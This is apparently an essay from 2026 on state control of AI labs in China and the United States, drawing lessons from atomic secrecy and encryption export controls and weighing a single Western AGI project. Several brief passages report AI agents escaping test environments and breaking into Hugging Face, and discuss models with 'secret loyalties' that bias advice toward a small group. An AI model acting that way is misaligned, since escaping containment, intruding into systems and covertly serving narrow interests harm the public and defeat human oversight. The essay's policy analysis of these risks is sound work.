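The Chinese state can direct an AI company without owning it, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how. Government departments and state-owned firms are large customers, so they can favour models that meet official standards. The state also builds and leases out computing power, which gives it influence over developers short of chips. The agency that supervises the largest state firms has urged them to invest in computing power and support open models. Officials can also give a company informal instructions.

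The same article argues that Beijing has good reasons not to go further. China's best AI companies depend on foreign research, commercial customers and young engineers who could work elsewhere. A ministry that took over DeepSeek might lose the engineers who make its computers useful. The article calls the alternative a "strategic exoskeleton", in which the state supports and controls firms that remain private.

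State direction makes it hard to separate a company's decisions from the government's. When a Chinese developer picks Huawei chips over Nvidia's, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it prefers them, wants a state contract or is following an instruction.

### Security as a permanent task

In April 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out a "holistic" concept of national security. It covered eleven fields, including culture, the economy, ecology and technology as well as military defence. Political security, which chiefly means the Communist Party's hold on power, came first.

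China's National Security Law of 2015 defines security broadly. Under the law, a country is secure when its political system, territory, people's welfare, economic development and "other major interests" face relatively little danger, and when it can keep them that way. The law also requires the state to speed up work on strategic technologies that are "self-reliant and controllable", meaning that no foreign supplier can cut them off or secretly interfere with them.

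Chinese law already treats AI as a security matter, so officials there do not have to persuade anybody that it is one, as American officials must when they want exceptional powers over AI. The theory of securitization therefore fits China poorly, because it assumes that security measures break with the normal rules, and in China they are part of those rules.

Officials summarise their policy as "coordinating development and security", meaning that they are supposed to pursue industrial growth and safety together without sacrificing one for the other. In an essay that Cowhig (2026) partly translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its main driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen also quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI.

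The protective part of this argument is strong. American officials have said openly that they want as large a lead as possible, and they have cut off Chinese chip buyers since 2022. A government in China's position would be negligent not to look for other suppliers. European officials reached a similar conclusion after a shutdown of less than three weeks.

The Chinese government's doctrine sets no level of self-reliance at which the emergency would be over. The government could set one, such as the point when hospitals, banks and power companies can run on Chinese chips alone. But the goal of "retaining the initiative" can never be finished, because it depends on how well rivals are doing. Particular rules do change, and officials have promised to review AI rules regularly and revise outdated ones, but they can update a restriction without asking whether the country still needs it.

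### Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain possible back doors. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to report their location, and cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or a "kill switch".

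In September the Financial Times reported that the administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that those in early construction had to remove any foreign chips.

The administration named a specific and plausible threat. Congress was considering location checks for chips, and a chip that can be controlled from abroad should not be in a government data centre. But the administration published no evidence that the H20 had a back door. Chinese laboratories could have taken the chip apart, and proof would have badly embarrassed the US government. An intelligence service might have reasons to keep such a discovery secret, but after more than a year without published evidence, it is more likely that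 nobody found anything.

The wider restrictions are also poorly matched to the threat, since a shopping website's data centre needs much less protection than the army's. Beijing weakened its warning in 2026 by preparing to allow some purchases of Nvidia's more powerful H200, much as Washington had weakened its warning about the H20 by taking a share of the revenue. China's cyberspace administration also did not say how Nvidia could clear itself of suspicion.

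Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American controls caused part of that fall. Chinese chipmakers gained customers, but the change also hurt Chinese AI developers. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but that DeepSeek could not get the training to work and went back to Nvidia's.

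### Manus and the limits on people

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, the maker of a popular AI agent, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese engineers had founded the company in China, then moved its headquarters to Singapore a few months before the announcement. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the state planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the takeover and told the parties to undo it.

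The office did not name a danger in its brief public notice. The most likely one is the loss of talent, because if Manus could leave for Singapore and sell itself to a large American company, other start-ups would follow. That matters to a country trying to become self-reliant. It is less clear which vital technology China would have lost, since Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The decision probably did more to warn other founders against leaving than to protect secret technology.

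Other AI specialists had faced travel limits before the founders did. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The second worry had a precedent in Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. The government published no rule on such trips, so researchers have nothing to appeal against and the advice has no end date.

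### Courts, newspapers and companies that can refuse

China's Foreign Investment Law makes a security review's decision final, so Meta could not ask a Chinese court to overturn it. American law also keeps courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign takeover. But in 2014, in a case brought by a Chinese-owned company, a federal appeals court ruled that the government must show the buyer its unclassified evidence and let the buyer respond.

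The two countries differ more on matters other than takeovers. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and keep selling to other agencies in the meantime. No Chinese AI company is known to have sued a security agency. Chinese judges work under the Party's leadership, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support intelligence work.

Chinese executives can lobby the government in private, but defying it in public is dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant. The head of a Chinese AI company who publicly refused the army's terms, as Dario Amodei did in the United States, could not expect to be running the company a year later.

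The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military, but outsiders can do little to check either view. Either way, the Chinese army can download an open model without asking the company that made it.

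Foreign newspapers broke most of the news about the chip orders and the travel advice, because the Chinese press cannot report freely on such matters. The Trump administration keeps secrets too, but American reporters and members of Congress can demand answers, as they did over its testing framework and Fable 5. The Chinese public has no comparable way to find out that a security measure was a mistake.

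### The warnings of November 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and flaws. To reduce the burden, companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for testing products under lighter rules. China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day. The agency had already promised faster legislation in July, and the government had put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

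On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a starker warning. The essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

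The concern is probably real. The Cyberspace Administration's safety framework of September 2024 already included the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, almost two years before American AI agents broke out of their test environments. A second version in 2025 added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a third version followed in September 2026. In May 2026 the administration and other departments issued guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, stopping and reversing improper behaviour. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage containing its warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

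But other dangers rank higher for the security services. The first of Chen's six risks is that "hostile forces" will use fake videos and automated accounts against the political system. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party mainly fears losing political control. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing also refused to slow down when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that China dismissed their warnings as "fearmongering", two months before *Qiushi* printed a similar one.

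The *Qiushi* essay also serves China's diplomacy. It accuses unnamed countries of defining security too broadly, imposing export controls and working through exclusive groups. It warns of a threat to human survival, yet recommends that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust between rivals, but it would leave cooperation on the most serious danger until last.

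Both readings can be true, since a government may fear a technology and still use that fear to its advantage. The sacrifices China makes for safety are better evidence of its concern than its publications, and so far it has made few. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and no regulator has publicly objected. The official warnings would be much more credible if the registration process began to include tests for dangerous abilities and regulators held back a leading Chinese model because of them.

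### An organisation in Shanghai

China wants the United Nations to lead the international governance of AI, but it has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. This was set up in Shanghai in July 2026, just before Xi opened a conference there. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the promises in his speech. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, and bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries.

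These offers meet a need. The *Qiushi* essay, citing the World Bank, reports that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the venture capital. An African government that gets trained staff and a working flood-warning system has more reason to listen to Beijing than to Washington, whose programme puts American dominance first.

The offers would give other countries little oversight. None of them would let another country inspect a Chinese model before its release, see the Cyberspace Administration's test results or delay a launch. In November, Wang made a more useful proposal, calling for countries to coordinate on reporting flaws, warning each other of risks and responding to incidents, according to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026). Such a system would be easy to test, because the other members would soon notice if China reported only other countries'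 flaws.

### How each country supplies the other's evidence

The dispute over the H20 shows how one country treats the other's precaution as evidence of a threat. An American proposal meant to stop smuggling gave the Cyberspace Administration grounds for suspecting the chips. Chinese companies then had to buy more from Huawei, and a stronger Huawei gives American officials another reason to tighten controls.

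Mythos set off a similar exchange. Anthropic had cited the model as a reason for America to keep its lead, and in September Chen cited it as evidence that China's critical infrastructure was in danger. He had some grounds, since the Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. China is responding by developing its own AI faster, which Americans who want to keep the lead will see as confirming their view.

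*中国AI威胁论* (Xie, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, describes half of this process well. In Xie's account, talk of a Chinese threat justifies restrictions, which then require more talk of a threat. Xie, who works at a think tank under the foreign ministry, wants governments to judge a technology by how people use it, not by who owns it. This standard is sensible, but Beijing did not apply it to Nvidia's chips or to Meta's purchase of Manus.

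The Cairo Review adds that each side overestimates the other's state control of AI companies. Chinese analysts treated the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that American labs must serve the state, although Anthropic is still refusing. Many American analysts assume that Chinese labs are effectively state property, although the Chinese government depends on them to operate as businesses. If officials believe these exaggerations, they have a reason to tighten control of their own companies, which would make the exaggerations more accurate.

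Contact between the two governments could correct some of this. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found little detail in China's record of the meeting.

### Whether American restrictions send users to Chinese models

The Cairo Review also argues that opaque American controls make Chinese open models more attractive, because Washington cannot switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. The reasoning is sound, and the June 2026 shutdown gave every foreign customer of Anthropic reason to consider it. The article has no figures showing that customers switched.

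The available download figures do not settle the matter. Phoenix cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese models had 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over a year, against 15.8% for American ones. Those figures first appeared in November 2025, seven months before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot have caused them. The planning agency counted more than ten billion downloads of Chinese models by mid-2026, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

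Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that leading Chinese models cost far less than comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Zhou also claims that Europe is adopting Chinese open models partly to depend less on a single American supplier, but gives no examples of customers who did so.

There is only one well-documented case of a user turning to a Chinese model because American ones were too restricted. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because it had found the restricted American models less useful. The switch was due to limits on the models rather than export controls, but it still shows that a defender in an emergency may choose whichever model works best for the task, regardless of where it was made.

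A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign customers with its American ones before and after 12 June. The shutdown cut off both groups, but only the foreign customers had to fear being cut off again because of their nationality. If they moved to Chinese open models in much larger numbers than the American customers did, the Cairo Review's argument would have solid support. Some may have chosen an open model from Meta or the French company Mistral instead. A downloaded Chinese model protects its user only until it goes out of date, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next one.

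## Atomic secrecy and encryption: how two earlier security claims ended

American controls on AI chips date from 2022, and the US government first used export law against a released model in 2026, so nobody can yet say what will end these measures. Two older American policies have a long enough history to suggest how they might end. In 1946 Congress made almost all knowledge of atomic energy secret, even from Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The government also restricted strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. It classed the technology as a munition and did not let companies sell it widely abroad until January 2000.

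### From joint project to American secret

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says that British officials thought they were ahead in 1941 and showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans, who now had a much larger programme, were reluctant to let British scientists join. The two governments pooled their work in August 1943 under the Quebec Agreement, which also barred either from using the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his own government about the agreement.

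In August 1946 President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the start, without an official having to classify it, and stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. The act made no exception for allies, and anyone who passed on restricted data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison. If the person had meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

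McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and a British physicist from the wartime project later went to prison. Brown notes that the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information".

### An end condition that depended on Moscow

The act set a condition for ending part of its secrecy. The United States would share nothing about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. The condition was reasonable in August 1946, because the American government had itself proposed such safeguards in June.

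A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal had drawn up the plan that March. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the facilities needed to make atomic weapons. Some people now want to adapt this idea for AI. The authority would also do research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, its planners thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat.

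Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban atomic weapons first, discuss enforcement later and keep the veto. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

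The Soviet Union could fairly object that Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the authority was working, while everyone else gave up the means of making them. The United States could fairly object to giving up its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Better drafting would probably not have helped, because Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

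After the talks failed, the McMahon Act's condition for ending its restrictions could not be met without the Soviet Union. Britain remained shut out because the Soviet Union had rejected international control, which Britain had supported.

### What the secrecy protected

American officials had a serious reason to guard the bomb. They were rapidly sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops still threatened Europe, so they relied on the bomb to deter an attack.

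The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had again named mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the mistake largely to confidence in the West's control of uranium. The United States and Britain had gained control of the rich ore outside America, and Western governments were restricting exports of equipment, so analysts assumed the Soviets could not have enough uranium for a large programme.

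There was good evidence against this assumption. An informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. That much calcium could have been used to extract up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted the evidence because it did not fit their estimates of Soviet ore, but the Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals.

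The ore controls hampered the Soviet programme, which had to use ore with as little as 1% to 2% uranium. Secrecy about bomb design came too late to help much. Before the McMahon Act passed, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already collected the designs he gave to the Soviets.

Fuchs's case is also the best argument for shutting Britain out. When he confessed in early 1950, he was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948, was also a Soviet spy. If the Americans had continued to share everything, these two men would have seen much of it. The act therefore probably kept some American research from Moscow, although Congress did not know who the spies were when it passed the law.

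### How Britain got back in

British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly," said the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. The ministers in charge of the economy, which was in very poor shape, were not at the meeting. About a year later, the two countries made a limited deal. The Americans gave Britain some technical information, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. Talks on a wider deal ended when Fuchs was arrested.

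Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States set off a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and in 1954 Britain decided that it needed one too. Meanwhile, the exclusion made defence harder for both countries. American bombers had been based in Britain since 1948, which made the country a target, but the British did not know the American war plan and so could not properly plan their own defence.

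Congress made small exceptions to the McMahon Act in 1951 and 1954. A 1955 agreement let the United States and Britain share information for defence planning and training, but it excluded weapon design, as the British defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1956). President Eisenhower thought the Act had been a mistake, according to Baylis, a historian of the relationship. But he did not get a major change through Congress until after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch made Americans suddenly feel vulnerable, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the two countries pool their efforts.

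The resulting law, *Public Law 85-479* (1958), let the president share weapon designs with an ally that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which in practice meant Britain. The president had to find that sharing would not pose an unreasonable risk, the ally had to promise to protect the information, and Congress had time to reject each agreement.

Requiring "substantial progress" made some sense, because helping a country that already has the bomb does not create a new nuclear power. But the requirement also rewarded Britain for doing what the secrecy was supposed to discourage. When experts from the two countries first exchanged information in August 1958, some of what the British provided "generally paralleled" what the Americans gave them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*. Britain had spent years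 and a great deal of scarce money rediscovering things its closest ally already knew.

Duplication continued. In July 1958, Macmillan told Parliament that American law still did not allow the transfer of complete weapons or their nuclear components (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, 1958). But the agreement has lasted, and a 2024 amendment made all of it indefinite (White House, 2024). Although Britain's exclusion ended, American law still keeps some atomic information secret as "restricted data".

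### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles and unscrambles messages with a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros). Someone who knows the scrambling method but not the key can try every possible key until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one. For much of the 1990s, American companies could export ordinary software with keys of at most about 40 bits, although Americans could use keys of any length at home.

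The table shows how long a machine that tries 88 billion keys a second would take to try every possible key. On average, it would find the right one in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | more than 100 billion billion years |

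The government wanted to be able to read foreign messages. In a statement included in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that if encryption products spread, foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could more easily hide their communications. The NSA helped decide what companies could export.

Weakening exported encryption can help a spy agency even though a determined foreign army could always write its own. Most people, including many of interest to the agency, use whatever encryption comes with their software. If American companies dominate the world's software and must weaken the version they sell abroad, the agency can read a great deal without breaking a good cipher. How much the NSA learned this way is not public, so outsiders cannot properly weigh that benefit against the drawbacks.

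Outsiders could also check an official claim about encryption. The government adopted the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and in the 1990s officials still said that breaking one DES message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Six months later, with the help of other computers, the group found another key in under 23 hours (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

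If a small non-profit could do this, so could a foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal gang. The export limit therefore also exposed American companies when they exchanged messages with foreign customers who had only the weakened software. Customers abroad could already get DES without American products, since a count in December 1997 had found it in 281 foreign products.

### Source code as speech

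Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that US export rules were absurd. The rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption system. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish Snuffle, the State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed an export licence.

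He sued in 1995. At the end of 1996 the government moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but he still needed a licence to put the code on the internet. He could publish the same code in a book without one, because the rules exempted printed text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation used this exemption and published the design of its DES machine only on paper.

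In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers write it for people to read as well as for computers, and that a licence requirement therefore restrains speech before publication. Such a restraint needs strict safeguards, but officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no time limit once a case reached the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges also noted that the government had not argued that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country.

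The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so the ruling did not settle the law. The government then changed the rules. The case went back to the lower court, which ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). By then, a government lawyer had told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, as Bernstein recalls in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

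### The relaxation of January 2000

The White House announced a new encryption export policy in September 1999, and the rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), American companies could sell encryption of any key length to foreign businesses and individuals after a technical review, and could usually start selling 30 days after applying for the review. People could post open source encryption code on the internet if they told the government where it was. The government kept its embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea and still required a licence to sell the more specialised products to foreign governments, which kept some control where the intelligence case for it was strongest.

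The rule also let American companies' foreign employees work on encryption without a licence, according to the bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The Commerce Department did the opposite with Fable 5 in June 2026, when it suddenly required a licence for Anthropic's foreign engineers.

The rule shows commercial pressure more clearly than the influence of the courts. Companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and the bureau promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. That October it eased the rules again for sales to the EU and eight other countries, including sales to their governments. The open-source exemption, though, looks like a response to Bernstein's case, since it allowed almost exactly what he had asked to do.

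The government never abolished encryption controls. A decade later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) was still revising the review procedures. By then, though, most companies had to file paperwork instead of facing a ban.

### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The export limits caused harm again in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. Many websites still supported "export-grade" methods from the 1990s because nobody had removed them. These methods used 512-bit keys of a different kind from DES keys. An attacker can break one by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a very large number into its factors, which is much easier than trying every key. As a result, 512-bit keys of this kind were weak by 2015.

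In the FREAK attack, which researchers disclosed in March, an attacker between the browser and the website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A bug made many browsers accept the weak key the website sent back, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key in a few hours on about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic between the user and the site. The researchers demonstrated the attack with the NSA's public website.

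Logjam, disclosed in May, used a similar trick against another way of agreeing on keys, and exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Many websites relied on the same 512-bit number, and after a week of calculations on it, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

Most of the people at risk had nothing to do with the foreign armies and smugglers the controls were aimed at, and many were American. Some legislators now want exported AI chips to report their location, which could create a similar risk. A mechanism for tracking or disabling a chip remotely may remain in the hardware long after the trade dispute is over, and someone else may learn to use it.

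### What ended each policy

The threat remained in both cases. The Soviet Union was more dangerous in 1958 than in 1946, and terrorists could still encrypt their messages in 2000. The policies changed because the restrictions no longer worked well enough to justify their drawbacks.

Rivals did the most to end these restrictions. Keeping bomb designs from Britain protected much less after Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs of their own. When foreign companies began selling good encryption, limiting American exports mainly sent customers to them. But catching up was not enough by itself, and Britain waited almost six years after its first test, until Sputnik made the Americans feel that they needed an ally's help.

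Companies and courts played little part in the atomic case. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the large plants and all the fissionable material, so no industry was losing foreign sales. In the encryption case, companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Sun wanted the rules relaxed, and Bernstein's lawsuit made the old rules legally risky to defend.

### Where frontier AI differs

Britain could catch up by building an atomic bomb, and a foreign software company could catch up by using keys too long for anyone to search. The hydrogen bomb later moved the target, but that happened only once in several years. Frontier models improve every few months, so a restriction on whichever models are most capable can stay in place however much others catch up. A restriction on a fixed ability, such as completing a particular simulated attack, is more like the limit on key length, because everyone can see when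 foreign products have passed it.

Building a frontier model, like building a bomb, takes scarce equipment, so chip controls may slow a rival down as the ore controls did. But a finished model can be copied like encryption software, so a single theft or publication of the weights would make further secrecy about that model almost useless.

The AI industry is also less united than the software industry was. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, but Anthropic supports controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Pressure from companies may therefore keep some restrictions in place.

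Bernstein's case would be of limited help to an AI developer. The judges protected source code because people can read it, and declined to say whether the same applied to object code, the version a machine runs. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. The court's objections to unlimited discretion and delay fit Lutnick's letter of June 2026 fairly well, but the judges reached them only after finding that the rules restricted speech.

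Official claims are also harder to test. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could build its machine because the design of DES was public. Outsiders can test a closed model only if the developer gives them access, and Britain's AISI found it could lose that access at the US government's request.

The 1958 law could still be a useful example for sharing AI with allies, because it stated its conditions publicly and gave Congress a say. But its requirement of "substantial progress" would be a bad one to copy, because Europeans would have to spend hundreds of billions on their own frontier model before America would trust them with one. A bank or a cybersecurity agency only needs to show that it can keep the model safe and will use it for defence.

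## Proposals for one overseer or several

After 1946 a single American agency controlled atomic energy. Some researchers have asked whether frontier AI should also have a single owner, or at least a single authority in charge. Other proposals would divide oversight among bodies such as licensed auditors, a federal regulator, the testing institutes of several countries and an international agency.

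### The case for a single project

A single project would either merge the leading American companies' work on their best models or shut down every effort but one. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person.

A company that finds a worrying flaw a week before launch knows that a competitor may get ahead if it stops to investigate. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could delay the launch by a month to investigate.

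A single project would also have fewer places to guard. Suppose five companies have models worth stealing, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 41%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, and it could probably also get the protection that intelligence agencies give their own secrets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers.

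In an emergency, a president could halt a single project with one order. When there are several companies, officials may stop one company's model and leave a similar one on sale, as the Commerce Department may have done with Fable 5 in June.

Belfield proposes that governments and companies from the United States and allied countries train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later. Belfield expects such a partnership to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or one large technology company. It would also give European governments a place in the project, so they would no longer have to ask a company in San Francisco for access.

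### What a single project would put at risk

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues concluded that nobody should be confident that centralising Western AGI development in one project would be good. They tentatively guessed that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

They also doubt that the benefits are as large as they look. Regulation could slow all American companies equally, and competition gives companies a reason to examine each other's models and publish safety research. Pooling America's chips might lengthen its lead over China and leave more time for caution, but China might pool its own chips in response. It would also be politically hard to pause a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

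On theft, they reply that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. The second point matters more. In the example above, the single project is safer unless its own risk rises from 10% to more than 41%. Five companies would together be as safe as one project if each cut its risk from 10% to about 2%. That would be difficult, though these companies could afford to spend a great deal on it.

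The danger of concentrated power is harder to fix. People trying to seize a government have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse. A small group that alone controlled far superior AI could use it to do much of their work. Hadshar and colleagues worry especially about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in a model to serve its developers or a small circle of people. Such a model might give thousands of officials advice slightly biased in the group's favour. If there are several projects, engineers at the others have the skill and motive to expose this, whereas if there is only one, hardly anyone outside it would know how to look.

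A single project would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have to use much weaker ones. It would work more closely with the government than five companies could, if only because a president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five. A charter could require the project to share its models and submit to inspection. But unlike a company that stops selling, the project would not lose customers if it broke the rule on sharing. Hadshar and colleagues had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

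Some readers disagreed with the analysis by Hadshar and colleagues. One pointed out that a coup is a danger only if people remain in control of AI. Someone who expects AI itself to escape control should care whether the first project is careful, and much less about how many projects there are. This disagreement affects the conclusion, because Hadshar and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many in their field do. Another reader thought centralising would slow progress enormously, as it supposedly did in fusion research once most of the money went to a few huge reactors. A third replied that fusion research had probably been slow because it needed better magnets and materials. For people who want more time to make AI safe, slower progress would be a reason to centralise.

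Hadshar and colleagues think how well an arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. They suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then give many companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

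The dispute over Fable 5 supports keeping the companies independent. Anthropic could challenge the government's evidence by running Amazon's test on competitors' models and showing that those models found the same flaws. Under a single national project, there would have been no competitors' models to test.

### Control without ownership

A government can gain much of this control while shareholders still own the companies. In "soft nationalization", the state gradually takes over important decisions at private companies through contracts, security rules, licences and informal pressure. Officials might vet a company's staff, limit its customers, ration its chips or require it to work on defence projects. It is hard to say exactly when regulation becomes soft nationalization, because each step can look modest.

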